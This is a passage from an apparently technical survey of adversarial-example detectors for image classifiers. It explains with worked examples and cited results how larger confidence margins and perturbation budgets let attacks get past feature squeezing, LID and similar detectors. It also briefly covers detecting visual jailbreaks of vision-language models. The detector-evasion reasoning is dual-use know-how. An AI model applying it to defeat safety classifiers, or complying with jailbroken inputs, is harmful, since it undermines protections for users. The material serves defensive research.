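| RLT | 99.9% | 99.99% | 96.0% | 97.6% | 99.99% | 91.2% |
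| BEYOND | 98.9% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 96.3% | 95.5% |

Combining the scores protects against the failure of either one, such as RT's failure on Square. But on Carlini–Wagner examples from ImageNet, the combination did worse than either score alone.

The 99.99% AUC for AutoAttack is hard to believe. In another test with the same dataset and classifier, and apparently the same budget, RLT caught 88.9% of AutoAttack examples at a false-positive rate of 5% and only 93.9% at 50%. With those rates, the AUC can't be above about 97%, so the two results can't come from the same set of examples.

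Detectors can raise many false alarms on harmless changes that were missing from the calibration images. With its threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, RLT flagged 35% of ordinary images with added noise and 79% of pixelated ones.

Yun and colleagues also varied the perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 from 0.01 to 0.1, using versions of the detector trained for less time. RT generally improved as the budget grew, while LT often got worse. A larger budget lets the attack make the classifier more confident in the wrong answer, which lowers the entropy term in LT and probably makes the output more stable under the transformations. The same perturbation has to change the activations more somewhere in the network, which helps RT. RLT's AUC changed more smoothly with the budget than RT's or LT's and generally rose.

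## Why larger perturbations get past comparison and distance detectors

RLT's two scores respond differently to a growing perturbation budget, and the detectors that Chen and colleagues call feature-based show a similar split. Comparison detectors usually get worse as an attack pushes harder toward the wrong class. Distance detectors can get worse or better, depending on where the attack moves the activations.

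### When the altered copy gets the same wrong answer

A comparison detector has no access to the true label, so it gives two matching answers the same low score whether they are right or wrong.

Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 10 points higher for "cat" than for "dog". An attacker raises the "dog" score until it leads by κ, a gain of 10 + κ points. Suppose also that squeezing the image removes 60% of that gain. With κ = 10, the attack gains 20 points and squeezing removes 12, so "cat" leads by 2 on the squeezed copy. The probability of "dog" drops from almost 100% to 12%, and feature squeezing's score is 1.76, well above its CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14. With κ = 30, the attack gains 40 points and squeezing removes 24, so "dog" still leads by 6. Its probability stays above 99%, and the score is 0.005, far below the threshold.

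More generally, if the true class starts $a$ points ahead and squeezing removes a share $r$ of the attack's gain, the wrong class keeps its lead when

$$\kappa > \frac{a \, r}{1 - r} ,$$

which is 15 in this example. An attacker can satisfy this by raising κ or by lowering $r$, that is, by choosing changes that the squeezer doesn't remove. A larger pixel budget can help with both. For instance, rounding to 5 bits erases most shifts of 0.010 but few shifts of 0.031.

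Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, measured the effect of the margin directly. They took 100 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and kept the classifiers, squeezers and thresholds of Xu and colleagues, so that only the attacks changed. Xu and colleagues had run the Carlini–Wagner attack at κ = 10, and Sharma and Chen raised κ from there. These are their CIFAR-10 results for an untargeted attack and for one that aims at the class with the lowest probability:

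| κ | Untargeted, share passing the detector | Untargeted, mean L2 change | Least likely class, share passing | Least likely class, mean L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 0% | 0.45 |
| 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 6% | 1.01 |
| 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 94% | 2.13 |
| 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 100% | 4.96 |

With only 100 images, each share could be off by up to about 10 points, but the trend is much bigger than that.

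Not all of the perturbations that got through were large. At κ = 30, where 78% of the untargeted examples passed, the mean L2 change was 0.71, less than half of the 1.7 that the standard L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows on a CIFAR-10 image. The largest change to any single value averaged 0.073, or about 19/255, so strictly enforcing that budget would still rule out many of them.

Perturbation size also doesn't explain why the two kinds of attack pass at different rates. At κ = 30, the examples aimed at the least likely class had changed the image more than the untargeted ones, but only 6% of these targeted examples passed. The simple model gives a possible explanation. Suppose "truck" starts 25 points behind "cat". To lead by 30, the attack has to gain 55 points. Squeezing removes 33 of those points, which leaves "truck" 3 points behind, so the detector flags the image. A truck attack needs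 a margin above 37.5 to survive the same squeezing that a dog attack survives with a margin of 15.

EAD, the attack that also keeps the sum of the absolute changes small, often got past the detector at a lower margin. On digits at κ = 20, 80% of its untargeted examples got past it, compared with 15% of the Carlini–Wagner examples. The L2 changes were similar, at 2.77 for EAD and 2.47 for Carlini–Wagner, but EAD concentrated its changes in fewer pixels. Its absolute changes added up to 15, compared with 27 for Carlini–Wagner, and its largest single change averaged 0.92, compared with 0.67. One of the squeezers for digits rounds every pixel to black or white, so a few near-total changes survive it better than many partial ones. In the model's terms, EAD probably has a lower $r$.

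Sharma and Chen also raised the pixel budget, using iterated FGSM. On CIFAR-10, all untargeted examples got past feature squeezing once the largest change reached 0.070, or about 18 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. On digits, the attack needed a change of 0.9, enough to turn a black pixel almost white, and Sharma and Chen acknowledge that those images are clearly distorted. Feature squeezing on digits therefore holds up well against iterated FGSM until the perturbation is obvious, but it doesn't hold up against EAD.

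### When the activations reach the wrong class's normal range

To get past a distance detector, an attacker has to move an image's activations close to those of ordinary images. Suppose a layer has a single neuron, whose value is around −2 for ordinary cats and around +2 for ordinary dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. The classifier answers "dog" whenever the value is above 0.

Suppose an attacker starts with a typical cat at −2. Moving it to +0.1 changes the answer but leaves it 1.9 from the nearest centre, or 3.8 standard deviations, and only about one ordinary image in 7,000 lies that far out. If the attacker moves the image on to +1.8, it is 0.2 from the dog centre, or 0.4 standard deviations. About 69% of ordinary dogs are farther from their centre than that, so a threshold strict enough to flag this image would flag them too.

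With a threshold of 1.96 standard deviations, which flags 5% of ordinary images, this detector flags values between −1.02 and +1.02 and values beyond 2.98 in either direction. It catches an attacker who overshoots to +3.5, which is 3 standard deviations out. As the attack gets stronger, the detector catches it, then misses it, then catches it again.

Real layers have many neurons, so a detector may still catch an attack through its effect on the others. Suppose a second neuron has a standard deviation of only 0.1 among ordinary images, and the attack shifts it by 0.5 while moving the first neuron to +1.8. The first neuron looks normal, but the image is now 5 standard deviations from the dog centre. An attack can therefore move an image deep into the wrong class and still leave it far from that class's ordinary images.

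LID, the detector based on how quickly the distances to an input's neighbours grow, is a good test case because researchers have varied the margin for it. Ma and colleagues trained it on Carlini–Wagner examples with a margin of zero, and other researchers then got past it by using a larger margin. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, asked whether better training data would fix this. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 at margins from 0 to 40, using Ma and colleagues' own networks. For each margin they trained a separate LID detector on the same attack at the same margin. They also trained a detector on all five margins together. The results for Carlini–Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 were:

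| κ | Trained on the same margin: detection rate | Trained on the same margin: AUC | Trained on all margins: detection rate | Trained on all margins: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% | 99.1% | 44.6% | 84.2% |
| 10 | 65.4% | 93.9% | 43.1% | 83.2% |
| 20 | 43.2% | 83.2% | 42.7% | 82.2% |
| 30 | 43.3% | 82.9% | 43.7% | 82.0% |
| 40 | 40.4% | 82.9% | 41.7% | 82.1% |

The detection rate fell by more than half even though the training data matched the attack, which is about the most favourable condition a defender can hope for. Lu and colleagues don't report false-positive rates with these detection rates, so part of the drop could come from the detectors having different thresholds. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also fell, from 99.1% to 82.9%.

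The one-neuron example explains why the AUC fell as κ grew. If the activations at κ = 40 look like those of ordinary images of the wrong class, a trained detector has no difference to learn, however many examples it is trained on. But the example also predicts that the detector should end up guessing, and the AUC instead leveled off at about 83% from κ = 20 onward. Many of these examples therefore still differed from ordinary images at every margin. The difference could be in the earlier layers, where the activations of an altered cat image still resemble those of other cats, or in directions in which ordinary activations hardly vary.

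The detector trained on all margins had five times as many adversarial examples to learn from, yet it caught only half as many of the κ = 0 examples as the detector trained on those alone. Lu and colleagues call this surprising and offer no explanation. One possibility is that low-margin and high-margin examples differ from ordinary images in opposite directions. Suppose that in some layer ordinary images have an LID of about 20, low-margin examples have 30, and high-margin examples have 12. The logistic regression gives each layer a single weight, so it can treat either high or low values as evidence of an attack, but not both. Most of the training examples had a margin of 10 or more, so the regression would learn to flag low values in that layer, which would not help it detect κ = 0 examples.

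LID's detection rate also depends on more than the margin. On CIFAR-10, LID caught only 42.9% of EAD examples with a margin of zero (κ = 0), 60.4% at κ = 10 and 41.3% at κ = 40, under one of the two rules that Lu and colleagues used to pick the best EAD example. EAD and Carlini–Wagner both stop at the class boundary when the margin is zero, so position relative to the boundary can't explain why LID caught 42.9% of the EAD examples but 89.2% of the Carlini–Wagner ones.

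A wide margin also makes an example more likely to fool a network the attacker has never seen. Lu and colleagues made Carlini–Wagner digits on one network and tried them on another. The second network classified 98.9% of them correctly at κ = 0 and 5.2% at κ = 40, and its LID detector flagged 36% of those at κ = 40. On CIFAR-10 the examples transferred badly, and the second network still classified 84% of them correctly at κ = 40.

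### The same attack at growing budgets

How an attack uses a larger pixel budget depends on its method. In their 2021 comparison, Aldahdooh and colleagues ran PGD on CIFAR-10 with budgets in three norms, so readers can compare several detectors on one attack as the perturbation grows.

Two of these detectors are new here. DNR (deep neural rejection) trains classifiers on the activations of several layers, using only ordinary images, and flags an input if no known class gets a high enough probability. SFAD uses small neural networks for the same purpose and adds a measure of uncertainty. Both are close relatives of distance detectors, because an input fails when its activations don't resemble those of any class. The table orders the budgets by the largest L2 change they permit:

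| PGD budget | Largest L2 change permitted | Feature squeezing | LID | DNR | SFAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 in L2 | 0.25 | 73.6% | 30.5% | 30.5% | 35.0% |
| 0.3125 in L2 | 0.31 | 67.1% | 51.8% | 26.1% | 24.1% |
| 0.5 in L2 | 0.5 | 45.4% | 78.0% | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| 8/255 in L-infinity | 1.7 | 8.2% | 94.4% | 11.3% | 29.5% |
| 16/255 in L-infinity | 3.5 | 0.2% | 99.2% | 25.1% | 52.9% |
| Ordinary images flagged | | 5.1% | 0.3–23.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

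Feature squeezing gets steadily worse as perturbations grow, as the simple model predicts. At 16/255 it flags attacked images about 25 times less often than ordinary ones, because PGD makes the wrong answer more stable under squeezing than the right answer is on many photographs. A defender can't easily fix this by flagging images with suspiciously low scores, because confident ordinary images have very low scores too. On digits, 95% of them score below 0.003.

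Larger perturbations do not weaken feature squeezing against every attack. Aldahdooh and colleagues also ran FGSM at 8, 16 and 32 steps, and the detection rates were 29%, 35% and 33%. FGSM at 32 steps changes the image far more than PGD at 8 steps, yet feature squeezing caught it four times as often. FGSM takes a single jump, and a longer jump adds little to the wrong class's lead, while PGD uses a larger budget to keep raising the wrong class's score. On digits, where the squeezers suit the images best, the detection rate against PGD in L2 fell only from 98% to 86% as the budget doubled from 1 to 2.

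LID's detection rate moves the opposite way, and it catches almost all adversarial examples at the larger budgets. This result is stronger because LID also flagged fewer ordinary images, 17% in the test at the smallest budget and 0.3% in the test at the largest. Aldahdooh and colleagues retrained LID for every attack and budget, so the table doesn't show how well it would detect attacks at a budget it hadn't trained on.

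This seems to contradict Lu and colleagues, who also retrained LID each time and found that it got worse. The difference probably lies in the attacks. Once the Carlini–Wagner attack reaches its margin, it works only on shrinking the perturbation, so the image ends up in the wrong class with little unnecessary movement. PGD doesn't minimize the perturbation and uses whatever budget it has. In the one-neuron example, it overshoots or disturbs other neurons along the way. Ma and colleagues' BIM tests fit this account, because LID did much better when BIM ran for 50 steps than when it stopped at its first success.

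DNR and SFAD follow the pattern from the one-neuron example most closely. Both catch about a third of the examples at the smallest budget, do no better than chance at an L2 budget of 0.5, and recover when the budget grows further. Neither detector trains on attacks, so the recovery can't come from having seen larger perturbations in training. But on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, both were still getting worse at 16/255, where DNR caught 16% and SFAD 14%.

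MagNet's reconstruction error, which measures how badly an autoencoder copies the image, shows an even sharper change. On CIFAR-10, Aldahdooh and colleagues found that it caught 0.7% of FGSM examples at 8 steps, 3.1% at 16 steps and 100% at 32 steps, while flagging 0.8% of ordinary images. Against FGSM, MagNet reliably caught only the large perturbations, although Chen and colleagues expect those to be its weakness. PGD at 16 steps still got past it nearly every time, because the perturbation was too small to spoil the copy.

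### What the AdvCheck experiments say about size

Chen and colleagues support their claim with their results for ANR, the detector that denoises an image according to how complex it is and checks whether the label changes. They write that its detection rate decreases when perturbations are larger, and their example is AUNA, the attack that adds random noise until the classifier errs. These are ANR's rates on two of their six classifiers, next to the budgets they list for each attack:

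| Attack | Listed budget | VGG19, CIFAR-10 | VGG19, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.2 in L-infinity | 72% | 84% |
| BIM | 0.3 in L-infinity | 88% | 94% |
| PGD | 0.3 in L-infinity | 88% | 94% |
| Boundary | 0.2 in L2 | 85% | 76% |
| PWA | 0.3 in L2 | 75% | 41% |
| AUNA | 0.2 in L2 | 52% | 34% |
| Ordinary images flagged | | 8% | 4% |

PWA, the pointwise attack, starts from a heavily altered image that already fools the classifier and searches for one closer to the original.

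These rates compare different attacks rather than one attack at several perturbation sizes. Even when two attacks measure their budget in the same norm, the results often don't fit the claim that larger perturbations are harder to detect. On all six classifiers, ANR caught more PGD examples at 0.3 than FGSM examples at 0.2. On CIFAR-10, it caught 85% of the Boundary examples but only 52% of the AUNA examples, although both attacks have a listed budget of 0.2 in L2.

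ANR's 88% detection rate on PGD examples also suggests that the real perturbations were smaller than the listed budgets. Feature squeezing, which uses similar operations, caught only 0.2% of PGD examples at a budget of about 0.06 in Aldahdooh and colleagues' tests, so 88% at five times that budget is hard to believe.

AUNA is a real weakness for ANR, whatever its size. Random noise may have to be much stronger than a gradient attack before the classifier errs, so that too much of it remains after denoising. Or AUNA may succeed mainly on images the classifier already found difficult, where denoising is unreliable. Chen and colleagues' numbers can't distinguish between these explanations.

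On some classifiers, distance detectors also catch fewer AUNA examples than FGSM examples. On the ResNet20 trained on traffic signs, NNIF, which compares an input's nearest training images with the most influential ones, caught 71% of AUNA examples and 88% of FGSM examples. On MobileNet, LID caught 65% of AUNA examples and 84% of FGSM examples. But NNIF caught 96% and 94% on the CIFAR-10 VGG19 classifier, and LID caught 83% and 84% on AlexNet. ANR did worse on AUNA than on FGSM on all six classifiers, by 19 to 51 percentage points. These comparisons are between different attacks, so they don't show that perturbation size caused the gaps.

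These results are consistent with the claim that a perturbation's effect inside the model matters more than its size. A comparison detector fails when the wrong class keeps enough of its lead after the alteration, and a distance detector fails when the activations are close to ordinary ones. A larger perturbation budget makes both failures more likely for attacks that use it to strengthen the wrong answer, as PGD does, but makes little difference for FGSM.

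### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The tests with a varying margin date from 2018 and used small images and older networks. More recent work has mostly varied the budget, and has often found small perturbations harder to detect. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports a test of EPS-AD, a detector that uses an image-generating model to estimate how far an input is from natural images. Its average AUC was 94% at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, and notably lower at 4/255. The attacks were absent from the detector's training data and were built on a different network. The paper concludes that current detectors already handle the larger budgets well, and therefore uses 4/255 as its main setting.

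Trained detectors outside image classification can also do better against larger perturbations. In *ReLATE+* (2025), which works on time series such as sensor readings, detection accuracy rose sharply when the perturbation budget increased from 0.01 to 0.1. In contrast, *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) tested a detector on graph data against a detector-aware attacker and reports that a larger budget helped the attacker throughout. On one dataset, the detector's AUC fell from 90% to 66%.

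Yun and colleagues retested the older distance detectors on a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.05 for FGSM and 0.02 for PGD. DkNN, which checks whether an input's neighbours carry the predicted label, had an AUC of 62% on FGSM and 51% on PGD, which is about the same as guessing. LID scored 74% and 68%, even though it had trained on the same attacks. PGD was harder to detect despite its smaller budget, probably again because its repeated steps move the activations to where the neighbours agree on the wrong label.

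The budget and the margin are not independent, because a small change to the input can only change the class scores so much. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, turn this into a detector. They start from the network's Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how fast its outputs can change as the input changes:

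$$\| f(x_1) - f(x_2) \| \le L \, \| x_1 - x_2 \| .$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of class scores. Before the attack, the true class has the highest score, so any wrong class's lead over it is zero or less. A perturbation of length at most $\epsilon$ can raise that lead by at most $cL\epsilon$, where $c$ is a constant. After a successful attack, the wrong class therefore leads its nearest rival by at most $cL\epsilon$. A detector that refuses every input whose top class leads by $cL\epsilon$ or less catches every successful attack within the budget, however it was made.

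The detector also rejects ordinary images with a small lead. Suppose $cL$ is 20. With a budget of 0.1 in L2, the detector rejects every input whose lead is 2 or less. With a budget of 0.5, it rejects every input whose lead is 10 or less, which may include a large share of ordinary photographs. A larger budget therefore leads to more false alarms with this detector, whereas with feature squeezing it leads to more missed attacks.

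Nobody can calculate a useful value of $L$ for most standard networks, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it for each input by measuring how the lead responds to small changes. Relying on an estimate weakens the guarantee. On a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10, their detectors caught every successful attack they tested within the budget, but the proof covered only 62% to 82% of those examples.

With a budget of 0.1, their method caught all the adversarial examples on a vision transformer and flagged 3.6% of ordinary images. A²D, which judges an input by how easy it is to attack again, caught 89.5% and flagged 11.2%. But on the CIFAR-10 VGG16 with an L2 budget of 0.5, one of Zhang and colleagues' detectors flagged 93.6% of ordinary images. That budget is less than a third of the L2 length that the standard limit of 8/255 per pixel value permits on images of that size. When Zhang and colleagues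 trained the network on adversarial examples, which tends to widen its lead on ordinary images, the detector flagged 32.2% of ordinary images and still caught at least 99% of the attacks.

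## Detectors trained on known attacks: other perturbation sizes, other attacks

Zhang and colleagues' detector relies on a limit to how far any attack within the budget can push the class scores, but detectors trained on known attacks rely on no such limit. Their designers attack a few thousand images, label the results "adversarial" and the originals "ordinary", and train a second classifier to tell the two groups apart. LID, the Mahalanobis detector, NNIF and the latent neighbourhood graph (LNG) all include a step like this on top of a distance measure, while other detectors consist almost entirely of such a step.

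The labels mark which images are adversarial but not why, so the second classifier learns whatever separates the two groups. That could be a trace that every attack leaves, a trace of one attack at one perturbation size, or even a difference in how the files were saved. The detector catches larger perturbations or an unseen attack only if those images fall on the adversarial side of the boundary it learned.

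### A small network attached to a middle layer

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, froze its weights and attacked its 45,000 training images. They then attached a small convolutional network to one of the ResNet's layers and trained it to estimate, from that layer's activations, the probability that an image is adversarial.

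For FGSM and BIM, the detector worked best when attached to a middle layer, where the activations describe more abstract features than pixels but still retain each feature's location in full detail. For DeepFool, a later layer worked best.

The test sets were half ordinary and half adversarial images, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Detection accuracy was above 80% for every attack that cut the ResNet's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for those that cut it below 10%. The L-infinity budgets were only 1 to 4 steps out of 255, at most half the standard budget and too small for people to see. But 80% accuracy could mean that the detector catches 80% of adversarial examples and flags 20% of ordinary images, which is far too many false alarms for most uses.

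Metzen and colleagues suggest that detection works because attacks generate perturbations in a regular way. Many different perturbations would fool the classifier on any one image, and if an attack generated an irregular selection of them, a detector would have no consistent pattern to learn. They therefore expect a detector to transfer to a new attack only if that attack generates perturbations in a similar way to the attack the detector was trained on.

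### FeatureLens and its separability theorem

FeatureLens, by Yang and colleagues, computes 51 numbers from an image. Nine describe how the image's content divides between coarse and fine patterns, 39 describe how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels and in which directions, two measure edges and texture, and one measures how far the image lies from a reference set of ordinary images. A support vector machine (SVM), a small neural network or a set of decision trees then classifies the image from these numbers.

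When trained and tested on the same attack, all three versions were 97.8% to 99.9% accurate on FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet photographs.

Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that these statistics separate adversarial from ordinary images. Write $\phi(x)$ for the 51 numbers of an ordinary image and $\phi(x')$ for those of its adversarial version. Their linear classifier uses

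$$w = \phi(x') - \phi(x), \qquad b = -w \cdot \phi(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

The score $w \cdot \phi + b$ is then $-\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2$ for the ordinary image and $+\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2$ for the adversarial one, so the boundary lies halfway between them.

This is correct, but it holds for any two images with different statistics, including a photograph and a slightly blurred copy of it. A detector also needs one boundary that works for all images, not a separate one for each pair. Suppose edge density is the only statistic, and an attack raises it from 0.20 to 0.25 in one photograph and from 0.30 to 0.35 in another. A boundary at 0.225 separates the first pair and one at 0.325 separates the second, but no single boundary separates both because the second photograph's original value, 0.30, is higher than the first's adversarial value, 0.25.

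The theorem also requires the shift to exceed the normal variation within a class, but that isn't enough. For example, if ordinary images range from 0.20 to 0.30 and the attack raises half of them by 0.20 and lowers the other half by 0.20, the adversarial images lie on both sides of the ordinary ones. The only evidence for FeatureLens is therefore its test results.

### From one perturbation size to another

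The average squared difference between neighbouring pixels shows why many attacks leave larger traces as their budget grows. Suppose this average is 36 for an ordinary photograph, which corresponds to differences of about 6 brightness steps. An attack then shifts every pixel up or down by $\epsilon$ steps, in a pattern unrelated to the picture. Half the time, two neighbours shift in opposite directions, which changes the difference between them by $2\epsilon$. This adds $2\epsilon^2$ to the average, which rises to 44 for a budget of 2 steps, 68 for 4 and 164 for 8.

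If a detector is trained on this statistic alone with examples at 2 steps, its boundary ends up near 40, and examples at 8 steps lie far beyond it. If it is trained with examples at 8 steps instead, the boundary ends up near 100, and examples at 2 steps fall on the clean side.

On CIFAR-10 and on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, Metzen and colleagues found that detectors trained on small budgets worked reasonably well on larger ones, but detectors trained on large budgets did poorly on small ones. Their largest L-infinity budget was only 4 steps on CIFAR-10 and 6 on ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't show that training at 1 step prepares a detector for 16 or 32.

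Training on small perturbations can also fail altogether, because photographs vary a great deal in fine detail and a faint trace can get lost in that variation. On ImageNet, Metzen and colleagues' detector did no better than guessing when they trained it on an L2 version of BIM with a budget of 400 on the 0–255 scale, which averages about one step per value on a 224 × 224 image. A detector trained at three times that budget recognised the same small perturbations with 78% accuracy, so they did leave a detectable trace, but the detector could learn it only from stronger examples.

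Yang and colleagues tested FeatureLens on much larger perturbations, using visual jailbreaks. These are images altered so that a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text together, complies with a harmful request that it should refuse. Accuracy rose with the budget:

| Budget | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 86.82% | 93.0% |
| 32/255 | 92.41% | 95.8% |
| 64/255 | 94.83% | 97.0% |
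| No limit | 98.20% | 98.7% |

This is direct evidence that a feature-based detector can do better on larger perturbations. It is weaker evidence about unseen attacks, because Yang and colleagues mention both a training split of the jailbreak images and a "pre-trained" detector, so it is unclear whether the detector was trained on jailbreaks before the test.

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples*, train a U-Net, a network that turns one image into another, to output the perturbation hidden in an image. The training loss penalises any difference between the output and the true perturbation, which is blank for an ordinary image. It also penalises errors that the attacked classifier still makes after the estimated perturbation is subtracted. A second network then classifies the extracted pattern as coming from an attack or not.

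Dong and colleagues report accuracy of up to 100% on large perturbations. On ImageNet their detector scored between 99.95% and 100%, but they trained and tested it on the same three attacks (PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool). They also enlarged the perturbations for this comparison "to improve the performance of the detection methods". The 100% figure shows that large perturbations from a known attack are easy to detect, even when the attacker builds them on a different network.

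### From one attack to another

The results are much less regular when the attack changes. The table shows the accuracy of Metzen and colleagues' detectors on the ten ImageNet classes. Each column is a detector trained on one attack, and each row is a test attack.

| Tested on | Trained on FGSM | Trained on BIM, L-infinity | Trained on BIM, L2 | Trained on DeepFool, L2 | Trained on DeepFool, L-infinity |
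|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89% | 88% | 63% | 84% | 89% |
| BIM, L-infinity | 84% | 87% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| BIM, L2 | 66% | 74% | 90% | 88% | 87% |
| DeepFool, L2 | 61% | 66% | 78% | 85% | 81% |
| DeepFool, L-infinity | 80% | 83% | 69% | 83% | 91% |

Transfer often works in only one direction. The detector trained on L2 DeepFool reached 84% on FGSM, but the one trained on FGSM reached only 61% on L2 DeepFool. Metzen and colleagues conclude that detectors transfer best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones, where a strong attack fools the classifier often and is hard to detect.

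That rule doesn't determine in advance which attack to train on. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on DeepFool did not transfer well to the other attacks, while detectors trained on BIM transferred fairly well to DeepFool and FGSM. On ImageNet, the DeepFool detectors transferred best. The two experiments differed in network, perturbation budget and the layer that fed the detector, and any of these could explain the different results.

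Dong and colleagues found sharper failures. These are their accuracies on CIFAR-10, with a VGG19 classifier as the target in both training and testing:

| Trained on | Tested on PGD | Tested on Carlini–Wagner | Tested on DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.98% | 99.83% | 51.58% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 50.00% | 99.96% | 50.00% |
| DeepFool | 50.00% | 49.78% | 89.35% |

Half of each test set was ordinary, so a score of exactly 50.00% most likely means that the detector labelled every image ordinary. The detector trained on Carlini–Wagner examples apparently missed every PGD example, even though Carlini–Wagner perturbations are usually smaller. Training on small perturbations therefore seems to prepare a detector for large ones only when both come from the same attack.

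In the same experiment, detectors trained on attacks against one of three networks did about as well on the same attacks against the other two. Dong and colleagues could also train a version that identifies the attack from the extracted pattern. Because the pattern is specific enough to identify one attack, it is a poor basis for recognising another.

Training on several attacks at once seems to help. Dong and colleagues trained on all three and report high accuracy on AutoAttack, a momentum version of iterated FGSM, and an attack that changes a single pixel. Three other detectors did only moderately well on large unseen perturbations and very poorly on small ones. More varied training doesn't always help, though, since LID got worse at catching low-margin examples when it was trained on a mixture of confidence margins.

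FeatureLens transfers far better than the perturbation extractor, perhaps because its 51 numbers are too coarse to capture details specific to one attack. Its SVM version, trained only on PGD, was 98% accurate on Carlini–Wagner examples and 97% on DAmageNet. The lowest accuracy for any version was 86%, for the small neural network trained on Carlini–Wagner and tested on DAmageNet.

Yang and colleagues ran the same tests on two model-based detectors: A²D, which judges an input by how easily a further attack succeeds, and one that compares which neurons are active. These detectors averaged 83% to 86%, against 92% to 98% for the decision-tree version of FeatureLens. All these averages are slightly inflated because they include a mixed test set that contains the training attack. Still, the comparison contradicts the claim that feature-based detectors are the ones that fail on unseen attacks.

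Some of FeatureLens's lost accuracy comes from a misplaced threshold. Its decision trees, trained on PGD and tested on Carlini–Wagner examples, had an accuracy of 91.6% but an AUC of 99.8%, so almost every adversarial image still scored higher than almost every ordinary one. The operator could probably recover most of the lost accuracy by setting the threshold on ordinary images, as Yun and colleagues do for RLT.

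A near-perfect score on Carlini–Wagner examples is also somewhat suspicious, because those perturbations are tiny and the 51 numbers describe the whole image. If the ordinary photographs were resized or compressed differently from the adversarial ones, the detector could have learned that difference, and it would then appear to work on every attack prepared in the same way. Running ordinary images through the full attack pipeline with a perturbation budget of zero would test for this.

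Distance detectors also lose accuracy on attacks they weren't trained on. Yun and colleagues published AUCs for LID and LNG when the training data included the test attack ("seen") and when it did not ("unseen"). Carlini–Wagner appears only in the seen results, which suggests that the detectors in the unseen tests were trained on it.

| Test | LNG, seen | LNG, unseen | LID, seen | LID, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
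| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 99.9% | 98.5% | 73.6% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 91.4% | 63.1% | 68.0% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Square | 98.8% | 94.7% | 85.9% | 66.2% |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 99.5% | 96.9% | 99.2% | 90.3% |
| ImageNet, PGD | 98.4% | 89.6% | 98.1% | 52.6% |

On PGD, LNG lost 28 points on CIFAR-10 but only 9 on ImageNet, while LID lost 7 on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, where it ended up close to guessing. Neither detector is consistently more fragile. Both lost least on FGSM, which had a perturbation budget of 0.05, compared with 0.02 for PGD. That fits the idea that detectors transfer better to a new attack when its perturbations are larger, but FGSM is also a cruder attack, and the table doesn't show which of the two explains the smaller losses.

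Krakover and colleagues also tested two versions of the Mahalanobis detector, one tuned separately for each attack and one tuned without knowledge of the attack. The two have identical scores on FGSM, so the second was probably tuned on FGSM. Without attack-specific tuning, the AUC on PGD fell from 99.9% to 82.9% for a Wide-ResNet and from 91.5% to 13.1% for a ResNet34.

An AUC of 13% is much worse than guessing. Given an ordinary image and an adversarial one, the detector rated the ordinary image as more suspicious about 87% of the time. This can happen if FGSM moves activations away from the class centres while PGD moves them closer than those of ordinary images usually are, so that weights learned from one attack rank images wrongly for the other. With a ConvNeXt classifier, the same change of tuning did not lower the AUC (97.3% before and 98.3% after).

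### Attacks that do not look like noise

The attacks compared above all leave some scattered, noise-like change in the pixels, except perhaps DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. The neighbouring-pixel statistic described earlier shows how an attack can change pixels far more than any of them without adding such noise.

- An attacker who raises every red value by 40 steps exceeds the standard budget five times over. Neighbouring pixels rise together, so apart from values that reach the maximum of 255, the statistic stays at 36.
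- Blurring the image makes neighbours more alike and lowers the statistic, perhaps to 10. A detector trained on noise looks for high values. If it also flagged low ones, it would flag every photograph that is slightly out of focus.
- A sticker of 50 × 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224 × 224 image and can replace those pixels entirely. If the statistic is 300 inside the sticker and 36 elsewhere, the average is 49, which is normal for a photograph with a little more texture.

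Feature-space attacks should be hard to detect for the same reason. They alter an image's style or texture inside a network that can reconstruct the image, so the changed pixels form smooth, natural-looking patterns. In all these cases, the L-infinity budget is a poor guide to how easily a detector trained on noise can find the attack's trace.

Krakover and colleagues show how much a noise detector depends on perturbations resembling noise. One of their baselines estimates the amount of noise in an image with wavelets, a standard way of isolating fine detail. Across four classifiers, its AUC was 94% to 99.6% on FGSM and 87% to 97% on PGD, but only 50% to 51% on Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool. They found that Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool perturbations follow the edges in the picture, while FGSM and PGD perturbations resemble random noise.

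Size may also be part of the explanation, because Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool perturbations are usually smaller than those of FGSM and PGD, which here had a budget of 8/255. A noise estimate would miss very small perturbations whatever their shape.

Attacks that make large, smooth changes are a better test. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, tested their own detector and several older ones on 13 attacks, on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on a selection of them:

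| Attack | Kaul and colleagues' detector | Mahalanobis | Feature squeezing |
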